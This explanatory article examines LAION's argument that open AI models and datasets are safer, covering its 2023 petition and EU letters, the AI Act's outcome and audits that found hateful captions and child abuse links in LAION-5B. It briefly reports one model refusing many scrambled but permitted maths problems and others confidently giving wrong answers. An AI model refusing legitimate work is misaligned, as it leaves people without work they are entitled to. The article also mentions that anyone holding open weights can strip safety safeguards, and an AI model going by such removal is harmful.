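# LAION's argument that open-source AI improves safety, and its critics

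## What LAION is and why it says openness makes AI safer

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit association that publishes datasets, AI models and code for anyone to download. Its best-known work is LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.8 billion captioned images on the web, which the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used as training data. LAION's founders argue that AI is safer when data, code and models are public, because outsiders can then check them and no small group of firms controls them. Critics answer that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

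LAION began in 2021, shortly after OpenAI presented DALL-E, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, asked on several Discord servers what it would take to build an open equivalent. The project lacked data, so volunteers extracted image links and their captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They kept the pairs that matched according to CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a text. Three months later they had 413 million pairs. Less than an hour after they announced the dataset, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, wrote to offer support. Schuhmann gave this account to devmio, a site for software developers, in an interview that MLcon's *AI Strategy & Governance* carried in June 2023.

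Schuhmann organised all this without pay while still teaching physics and computer science. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the only outward sign of LAION at his house was its name in pencil on the mailbox. Jenia Jitsev, the scientific lead, heads a lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a German public research institute, and LAION's members trained models on its JUWELS supercomputer. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, joined when LAION-5B was mostly complete and lent idle processors from a cluster of several thousand. Schuhmann rejects the charge that this made LAION a satellite of the company. Falling Walls' *LAION* (2023) reports that the community had grown to more than 25,000 people. LAION has since moved into sound and video, and its recent releases include a 13-million-hour video dataset.

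### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

LAION works mostly on foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that hold what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model has public weights, training data and code, and this is what LAION means by "open source". LAION (2024) counted OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as closed, and Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and Google's Gemma as open-weight.

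LAION complains that nobody can repeat the research behind open-weight models. Suppose a company reports that a new training method raised its model's score on some test. The gain might come from the method, better data or more computing power, or the test questions might have been in the training data. Someone who downloads the weights can rerun the test and get the same score, but still can't tell which of these caused the gain.

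This distinction also matters for the safety argument, because much of the public dispute is about open-weight models, while several of LAION's reasons apply fully only to models whose data are also public.

LAION's boldest wording comes from a letter of September 2023, LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which describes open models as "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts". Behind that phrase are four claims:

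1. Outsiders can find and fix faults.
2. Others can verify what a developer reports about a model.
3. Independent researchers can study risks and prepare countermeasures.
4. Wide access prevents control by a few firms.

LAION tends to run these together, but they depend on different assumptions and could fail separately.

### Finding and fixing faults

LAION's argument is familiar from open-source software. An open model has a larger community examining it, so more people notice and fix its weaknesses, whereas a closed model gets only the oversight its owner arranges. LAION's example is Linux, the operating system with public source code. *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), the blog version of the letter, calls Linux "a paragon of security and robustness".

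In Linux, a stranger can read the code, find a bug and submit a correction. The maintainers check it and send it to users in the next update. For the comparison to hold, AI needs a counterpart to each of these steps.

For openness to make AI safer, someone has to be able to see a model's faults. Programmers write source code for other people to read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and outsiders mostly find bad behaviour by running the model and examining its output. They can do much of that with a closed model too. The people who find faults to repair them must also outnumber, or at least outpace, the people who find them to exploit them.

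The comparison with Linux also depends on being able to fix faults after release, and this is where it looks weakest. Linux users normally install an update because the bug it fixes exposes them to attack. But if a model's fault is that it will help with something harmful, the users who matter are those who want that help, and they can keep the old copy.

Datasets fit the Linux pattern better, since people can search them and read the entries. Schuhmann's example is *Have I Been Trained*, a tool artists use to check whether LAION-5B contains their work before asking the websites that host the images to take them down. Outsiders also found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset, and LAION later removed them.

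### Verifying what developers report

In the letter, LAION argued that a broad research community can repeat experiments on open models and so validate any claim about them. Jitsev tied this to safety in an interview for Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), where he said that when development is closed, nobody can independently check how a company made a model or what data went into it.

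The claim assumes that others have the means to repeat the work. Mehdi Cherti, another co-founder, said in the same interview that even comparatively small training runs quickly need 300,000 processor-hours, about 34 years on a single chip, so only groups with access to a supercomputer can repeat them. The claim also assumes that the results these groups verify are relevant to safety, but accuracy scores are only indirectly relevant.

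LAION's best demonstration is a study of CLIP. OpenAI had published the weights of several CLIP models but not their training data, a set of 400 million image-text pairs called WIT-400M. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of model on public LAION data with public code. They varied model size, dataset size (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs) and training length (3, 13 or 34 billion examples), using up to 1,520 processors at once. They tested the models on ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories without special training for the task, and on MS-COCO, where it must rank the right picture among its top five for a given caption.

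| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | MS-COCO retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI CLIP, size L/14 | WIT-400M (private) | 75.5% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP, size L/14 | LAION-2B (public) | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP, size H/14 (larger) | LAION-2B (public) | 78.0% | 73.4% |

The open version roughly matched OpenAI's on classification at equal size and clearly beat it on retrieval. The team also fitted a curve of the form E = βC^α, where E is the error rate and C is the computing power used for training. A more negative α means that errors fall faster as computing power increases. On ImageNet, α was −0.11 for the LAION models and −0.16 for OpenAI's, so ten times the computing power cuts errors by about 22% and 31% respectively. On MS-COCO retrieval, errors fell faster for the LAION models, with an α of −0.08 compared with −0.05 for OpenAI's.

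Since the architectures were identical and the training recipes similar, Cherti and colleagues suspected that the data caused the difference. The obvious next step would have been to train more models on WIT-400M, and they could not, because OpenAI had not released it. This is LAION's complaint about open weights in a concrete case: anyone with enough computers can extend LAION's side of the comparison, while OpenAI's side stops at the models it chose to publish. (LAION's side is not perfectly clean either. The volunteers had filtered their data with OpenAI's CLIP, so the public dataset depends partly on a model that nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild.)

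*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) again found that OpenAI's dataset scaled better on classification and LAION's on retrieval. It used many more measurements at smaller scales and a cleaned version of the LAION data. Three of the 2022 researchers took part, so the study is more a consistency check than an independent replication. Because LAION distributes links rather than images, its dataset can gradually become impossible to reproduce exactly, even though it is public. About 30% of the links were dead when this study was done, which left 1.4 billion pairs.

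Similar work now exists for language models. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides reference models with public training code, intermediate checkpoints and test procedures, so that anyone proposing a new dataset can compare it with a fixed baseline.

### A test that also worked on closed models

The other study that LAION researchers offer in support of openness has a less clear connection to the argument. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun, Jitsev and colleagues gave language models a children's puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The team combined four versions of the puzzle, which differed only in their numbers, with three styles of instruction, and ran each combination at least 30 times per model.

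Most models answered correctly less than 20% of the time. The best were two closed models, GPT-4o with 65% and Claude 3 Opus with 43%. Accuracy could vary widely with the numbers in the puzzle. GPT-4, for example, was nearly always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and nearly always right when she had four brothers and one sister. The models did well on the puzzle's component steps, such as working out how many siblings Alice has. Cohere's Command R+ got no puzzle right, despite a high score on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. The wrong answers often came with confident explanations, which the team regarded as a safety problem in itself, because a user with a harder question has no easy way to notice the error.

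These results appear to weaken LAION's argument. The researchers refuted strong claims about closed models with only paid outside access, and the closed models did better than the open-weight ones.

Their reply is that such a test can expose a failure without explaining it, and that it works only while the puzzle is absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided some evidence of the second problem. Released after the puzzle became public, it solved nearly all of the original versions but did badly on a close variant. The team reproduced the pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on examples of the puzzle (fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model at a small fraction of the original cost). Its score rose from near zero to near perfect on most of the original versions but fell sharply on the variant. That makes leakage a plausible explanation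 for Claude's results, but only Anthropic could confirm this by checking the training data. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the letter does, which is that outsiders can detect a closed model's failures but have trouble telling whether it succeeds because it has learned to reason or because it has seen the answers.

Newer models do much better, and the closed ones have improved most. In the expanded version of the study, OpenAI's o1-preview solved a harder puzzle about cousins almost every time, though o3-mini's accuracy on a puzzle about circles of colleagues still ranged from above 90% to below 10%. *OpenThoughts* (2025), another project with LAION researchers, reported that accuracy varied widely in open reasoning models trained on the outputs of stronger models, and much less in o1-preview and o3-mini.

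In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on competition mathematics. They scrambled the text of each problem in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the changes, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled problems. Five open-weight models had average accuracy drops of up to 54%. These were fairly small, at 7 to 120 billion parameters, so the gap may reflect size as much as openness. Still, these tests are evidence against the claim that public models are more reliable.

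### Preparing for risks

LAION's claim about safety research concerns dangers that have not yet appeared. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* that academics and enthusiasts would identify and address risks faster if they had the models and the training data, because a programming interface does not let them see what a model has learned. Schuhmann told devmio that if a few large labs perfected image generation in private and the technology then leaked, or someone copied it, society would be unprepared and university labs would have had no chance to study it.

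This argument assumes the technology is coming regardless, which Schuhmann said outright. If keeping a model closed would delay a dangerous ability by several years, defenders might benefit more from those years than from early access. The argument also assumes that early access helps defenders more than attackers, who receive the model on the same day.

Studying a model closely requires its weights and data, but it doesn't obviously require releasing them to everyone, as LAION proposes. LAION partly concedes this in its petition, which calls for public safety labs with security levels like those of biological laboratories, where recognised experts would do the high-risk work. A closed developer could in principle also give selected people this kind of access.

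### Keeping control out of a few hands

The petition also says that models as capable as GPT-4 are too important to be "exclusively controlled by a select few". It warns that schools, governments and whole countries are coming to depend on a handful of companies with little public accountability. Schuhmann told devmio that a company that controls the model can refuse a request it considers unethical, or block a customer whose work competes with its own products. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can't be cut off this way, and can fine-tune the model without asking permission.

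Publishing model weights spreads power widely only if the people who have the weights can use them. LAION's history suggests that they often can't. The volunteers had the data and the code but still needed Jülich's supercomputer and Stability AI's spare processors to train anything large. If computing power is the scarce resource, publishing models may mainly help those who already have plenty of it. Somebody must also keep paying to train models good enough to compete with the closed ones, and keep giving them away.

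This last claim is about who gets to decide how AI is used, so it could hold even if the other three failed. Even if outsiders proved poor at repairing models and closed developers submitted to thorough outside testing, a few companies would still control a technology that everyone else relied on. In that case, "inherently safer" would be the wrong description of open models. LAION would instead have to argue that independence from those companies is worth some added risk of misuse, and show how large that risk is.

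## The 2023 campaign against a pause and against strict EU rules

In the spring of 2023, LAION used these claims to oppose a call to pause AI development. In the following months it also wrote twice to the European Parliament, which was working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to take such risks. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent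 experts would audit. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute meant the pause to be narrow. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff explained that the pause would bind only the few companies able to train models larger than GPT-4, and would leave existing products and other research alone. They thought the companies might welcome it, since each felt pressure to keep up with the others. They also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They cited genetic engineering as a precedent. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and the Asilomar conference of 1975 then prohibited some of them and set rules for the rest.

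### LAION's answer

LAION published its petition on 29 March. Schuhmann and colleagues called slowing down "understandable but untenable". They argued that companies and states would carry on out of sight while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems. The version on a petition platform, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), criticises the pause more harshly, calling it "misguided". But it says the pause "might" do harm, where the version on LAION's own site says it "will".

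Schuhmann repeated the argument in April to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, quotes him calling a legislated slowdown "a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway". He expected companies such as OpenAI to continue their research whatever politicians decided, even if the companies could not release the results. But he said that a democratic process would have to settle the trade-off between a cure for cancer and a tiny chance of disaster. That position is similar to the institute's own complaint about unelected leaders, and it is in tension with the view that legislation to slow AI down is pointless.

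LAION had a point about secrecy, because the Future of Life Institute wanted a verifiable pause but governments had no system for verifying one. The institute's April 2023 policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, recommended that governments monitor computing in data centres and require chips that alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The institute acknowledged that six months might not be enough for all its recommendations.

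The worry about public researchers is less convincing. A pause would not have stopped anyone from studying existing models, and hardly any public group could train something larger than GPT-4 anyway. Outsiders couldn't examine GPT-4 because OpenAI kept it closed, and the pause would not have changed that. If anything, six months without bigger models would have given public researchers time to catch up. (Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which had lent LAION its processors, supported the pause, and the institute quoted him in its brief.)

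### A CERN for open models

LAION's alternative was a public research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that mostly European states fund jointly. In its petition, LAION asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to pay for at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train large models. The centre would publish its models and give researchers access to the training data, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. Schuhmann told Smith it would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. He wanted politicians and scientists to elect a board of professors, open-source researchers and medium-sized businesses. The board would quickly decide which applicants could use the machines, provided they passed "basic security checks".

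The petition's proposal for safety laboratories with biology-style security levels is hard to reconcile with the rest of its plan. Biologists use high-security laboratories to contain dangerous organisms. If a model is dangerous enough to need one, publishing its weights would release what the laboratory is meant to contain. If LAION would keep the weights inside, it accepts that some models should stay closed. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that the results of this safety research should be public, which leaves room for withholding the models, but they did not say whether they would.

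Read charitably, LAION wanted openness by default, with exceptions. The petition gives the laboratories the job of studying developments that would predictably do serious harm "according to broad scientific consensus". Models beyond GPT-4 would not have qualified as exceptions under this demanding test, because experts publicly disagreed about how dangerous they were. The institute instead wanted developers to hold back until they could show that a system was safe. Both sides accepted some restrictions but differed on what to do while experts disagreed.

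In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, presents oversight by elected institutions as a way to combine open release with responsible use. These institutions could decide what the centre trains and publishes, but they would have no control over copies on other people's computers.

### Would a public centre add to the race?

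People who wanted a slowdown objected that such a centre would speed AI up. One commenter on openPetition asked why anyone would want to accelerate research on ever more powerful systems without any idea how to steer them. Others argued for a slowdown through rival plans for a shared laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory for advanced AI and a ban on training runs elsewhere above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet and vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

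The plan depends on the ban. According to *Taking control* (2023), which recommends the same laboratory, a worldwide cap on computing power would let researchers there work without getting caught up in a dangerous race. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) similarly pairs a shared centre with an inspection body, and only countries that accept its rules could import large numbers of AI chips.

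LAION's proposed centre would not have limited anyone else, so companies could have responded to a strong public competitor by training faster. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version is a laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, and that it would do little for safety because the world lacks enforcement more than research. But a laboratory that lags behind the companies would hardly speed them up, so the two objections can't both fully apply. LAION could also reply that even a lagging centre would give outsiders large models with public training data to study, which they otherwise lack.

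The race objection applies better to more ambitious plans. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki asked for about 200,000 Nvidia superchips so that Europe could compete with the leading companies by 2026. They also wanted several tiers of security and access, which would remove the tension in LAION's plan but give up full openness.

LAION's petition ended with 3,627 signatures, about a ninth as many as the pause letter. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* gave the goal as 10,000. It is unclear whether any government received the petition. According to openPetition, the organisers never submitted it, but the timeline on the same page, which ends with the word "failed", gives 1 June 2023 as the submission date, four weeks before signature collection closed.

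### Two letters to the European Parliament

LAION had more influential supporters when it turned to the AI Act in April 2023. Parliament was settling its position, and the expected draft exempted many open-source components but not foundation models. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION welcomed AI oversight but warned that treating every foundation model as high-risk could make open development in Europe impossible. It asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services, and to make requirements "proportional to risk". It also asked for public supercomputers where researchers could test the highest-risk systems in a secure environment.

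The supporters included ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories, and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. Other signatories included Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented an influential type of neural network called the LSTM, and Robin Rombach, who co-developed Stable Diffusion.

Open Future had backed the petition but did not fully accept this letter. In Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), Zuzanna Warso agreed that the law should protect open development, but argued that foundation models carry risks that cannot be fully addressed at the application level, so developers must address them during research and development.

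The Future of Life Institute's policy brief argues that regulators can't easily work out in advance whom a general-purpose model might harm. Unlike a credit-scoring program, such a model has no fixed use, and it may have abilities that its developer hasn't noticed. The institute therefore wanted accredited auditors to certify general-purpose models before anyone deployed them. It also wanted measures against leaks, citing LLaMA, a Meta model that had spread online in March 2023 although the company had restricted access to it. The institute regarded the leak as a security failure, whereas LAION wanted large models to circulate freely.

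The six months called for in the pause letter ended in September 2023 without a pause, and the Future of Life Institute marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). That month LAION wrote to Parliament again, asking for more than before. It now wanted the law to favour open models over closed ones and to encourage companies to publish their base models while keeping the rights to specialised versions. Its main request was that regulation focus on applications rather than on the open foundation models beneath them. The new signatories included the board of ELLIS and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a commercial interest in lenient rules for published weights.

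This was a change of position. In April LAION had accepted rules for foundation models if they matched the risk, and had proposed secure testing for the most dangerous models. The September letter includes neither point. The difference matters most when there is no application to regulate. An authority can inspect a medical chatbot that a company builds on an open model, but it has no product to inspect when someone runs the weights at home to write malware. The authorities can punish that person afterwards, but only the model's developer could have reduced the risk beforehand.

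In October 2023 Jitsev signed a more cautious text, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, along with LeCun and some 1,800 others. The signatories granted that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that they can abuse proprietary ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They disagreed about how developers should release open models, and did not ask for an exemption from any law.

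### What the AI Act gave LAION

The AI Act became law in 2024. It has separate rules for applications and for "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models.

| LAION's request | Letter | Outcome in the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt open models from rules meant for closed services | April | Partly granted: fewer documentation duties, except for models with "systemic risk" |
| Make the rules proportional to risk | April | Largely granted: basic duties for most models, heavier ones for the most powerful |
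| Reconsider the vague term "general-purpose AI" | April | Refused: the Act defines the term and has a chapter on such models |
| Build public supercomputers for AI research | April | Outside the Act; the EU pursued computing sites separately |
| Regulate applications and not open foundation models | September | Refused |
| Favour open models and encourage their release | September | Granted only through the exemption |

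Article 53 exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture. The training data and code can stay secret, so the exemption covers open-weight models with a free licence as well as the fully open models that LAION had in mind.

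Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. According to the Act's preamble, a developer who charges for a model loses the exemption. Anyone who turns an open model into a high-risk application, such as software that screens job applicants, must also follow the rules for that application.

Models with systemic risk get no exemption from the documentation duties at all. Their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common estimate of this number is

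C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six arises because each weight needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Meta's Llama 3.1 models show where the line falls. The version with 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The version with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold.

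LAION's own proposed centre would have passed this threshold quickly, so its flagship models would have fallen outside the exemption LAION had requested. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would need about three days to perform 10²⁵ operations.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore proposed lowering their own limit over time. The AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold and classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

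### The Act in late 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a research project's commentary, describes later deadlines for some duties, simpler duties for smaller organisations, and new restrictions on AI-generated CSAM and non-consensual intimate deepfakes. None of these changes is specific to open models. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

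Enforcement of the rules for models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its whole evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. Both companies keep their leading models closed, so the Commission could in principle make them withdraw a model from Europe. If a model were open, the Commission could stop its official distribution but not the use of existing copies.

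### What became of the supercomputer and the pause

The EU's planned AI gigafactories continue the supercomputer idea. In 2025 the Commission envisaged about 100,000 advanced chips for each, the same number as in LAION's petition. Hoos and Irgens, who both signed LAION's April letter, object in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the plan lacks what made CERN work, such as a treaty between governments, stable public funding and independence from industry.

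The labs never agreed to the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than the pause, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

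## What outsiders found in the LAION-5B dataset

LAION-5B is the most direct test of LAION's claim that public scrutiny finds and fixes faults, because outsiders audited the dataset several times and LAION tried to fix the problems they found.

### How LAION made the dataset

Each of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries contains a link to an image, the image's caption, and a few computed scores, including an estimate of whether the image is pornographic. Anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset must first download the images from the websites that host them.

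Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the filtering in *LAION-5B*. They began with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl. CLIP converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, i and t, and the team measured how closely they agree with the cosine similarity:

sim(i, t) = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

LAION discarded English image-caption pairs with a similarity score below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the images. This improves the match between captions and images but does little to screen what the images show, since a pornographic image with a fitting caption passes easily.

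The team also used CLIP to find and remove illegal images. They kept legal pornography, about 3% of the total, and other offensive material, but tagged it so that users could decide what to leave out.

Schuhmann and colleagues published LAION-5B so that outsiders could trace a model's bad behaviour to its training data, and described the release as the community's first chance to "audit and refine" a dataset of this size. They strongly recommended that people use it only for academic research. But the makers of Stable Diffusion had already trained on parts of it, and LAION had no way to enforce the advice.

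### The first audits

Within weeks of LAION-400M's release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined the dataset, the 413-million-pair predecessor of LAION-5B, in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). LAION had published a search tool with the data, and harmless queries such as "aunty" returned pornography and images of sexual violence.

The search tool might have been at fault, so the researchers also downloaded all the captions and links. They selected the entries whose captions contained one of three ordinary words and counted how many also had an explicit term in the caption or link. The share was 34% for "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". Their list of explicit terms included "hot" and "adult", so some of these entries were probably harmless. Still, LAION's safety tag marked at most a tenth of them as unsafe.

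LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe. That could also be true, because the three words appear in only about 89,000 captions. But a model learns what a word looks like from the images captioned with it, so if a third of the "Desi" images are pornographic, it can learn to associate the word with pornography even though the overall share is low.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a larger dataset is also a worse one. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. A language program scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and the researchers calculated

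hate content rate = 100 × (captions scoring above 0.5) / (captions sampled).

The rate was 0.298% for the smaller dataset and 0.344% for the larger one, about 15% higher. The researchers report a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the first estimate's error range with the bottom of the second's. The larger size may not be the cause, because LAION had also lowered its CLIP threshold for English pairs from 0.3 to 0.28, which the researchers mention as a possible explanation. They also found hateful captions beside inoffensive pictures, which LAION's image-based safety score could not catch.

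These audits support half of LAION's claim, since people with modest resources found real faults, and the first audit was quick. But the faults were only partly fixed. Schuhmann and colleagues credit the 2021 findings with prompting better tags in LAION-5B, but they left most of the offensive material in. Google, which had built its image generator Imagen on LAION data, responded more strongly. It decided in 2022 not to release Imagen after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the dataset, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

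### The Stanford report

Child sexual abuse material is harder to audit than racist captions, because a volunteer who searches for it may commit a crime. The argument that open datasets are safer because many people can inspect them is therefore weakest for the most harmful content.

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harm, found a way around this. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the work began around September 2023. Someone outside Stanford had reported suspicious content in the dataset and had failed to get anyone to act. That person's examples produced no matches, but Thiel's team went on to develop a better method:

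1. They selected the entries that LAION's scores marked as most likely to be sexual. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could rule out mistakes.
3. They looked for entries that resembled the confirmed ones and sent those links to PhotoDNA too.
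4. To find images that no database contained, they used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. The Canadian Centre checked the most likely results.
5. They compared fingerprints in the dataset with a hash list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

Thiel (2023) published the Stanford Internet Observatory's results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the team had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content themselves.

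The validated images amount to about one in 5.8 million entries in the dataset. This is certainly an undercount. PhotoDNA accepts five queries a second by default, so checking every entry would have taken about 37 years. The team could check only the entries most likely to match. About 30% of the links they tried were already dead, although people who had downloaded the images earlier might still have them. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

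This report came at least 14 months after LAION's October 2022 paper on the dataset. By then, Stable Diffusion had spread around the world.

### Who knew, and who was told

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before publication. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed only links and had filtered them for illegal content. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the news agency Bloomberg and not from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION pointed out that security researchers normally warn the people responsible and give them time to act before a fault becomes public.

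This is a fair complaint, since an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner, although it would not have affected copies that others had already downloaded. LAION also had reason to look for the problem itself. 404 Media reported that messages on LAION's public Discord server showed its leaders had known since 2021 that CSAM might be in their data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) quotes Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, telling a researcher that LAION had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

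Known material was also the easiest part to remove. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION instead relied on CLIP and a set of keywords, and some of the keywords were legal terms that an image model handles poorly.

### The repair

Over the following months, LAION checked its dataset against lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known CSAM, as Thiel thought it should have done at the start. It obtained lists totalling about 16.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM online, and the Canadian Centre. Thiel also supplied a much shorter list. LAION had computed fingerprints of its own images in early 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare them with the lists without opening any links.

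| Source of the hash list | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. These links include the 1,008 that Stanford had validated and make up about one in every 2.6 million entries in the dataset.

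LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links that its partners knew of, and notes that many of them were probably dead. It also argues that the count refutes claims that there were many thousands. The first point is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because checking against a hash list can only find images that someone has already found and added to the list. The lists also differed greatly in what they caught. If LAION had used only the Internet Watch Foundation's, it would have removed 18 links and might have declared the dataset clean. The two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list.

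LAION's fingerprints were also exact, so changing a single pixel of a known image would have prevented a match, whereas PhotoDNA tolerates small changes. Thiel's count of 3,226 suspected images was already higher than LAION's "upper bound", although it included unconfirmed cases.

Publishing the repaired dataset risked exposing the links to abuse material, because anyone with the old version could compare the two and list the missing entries. Thiel had worried about this, and LAION obscured those links by also removing about 65 million other entries, which it selected using its pornography score together with suspicious keywords. As a result, only about one in 29,000 of the missing entries is a link that matched a hash list. The wider removal probably also caught some abuse images that were on no list.

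LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months after the withdrawal. A stricter version omits about 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the images might reveal private information about children. Critics had earlier objected to medical photographs of patients in the dataset, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. To download either version, researchers must state their affiliation and agree to conditions.

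### Could anyone have audited a closed dataset?

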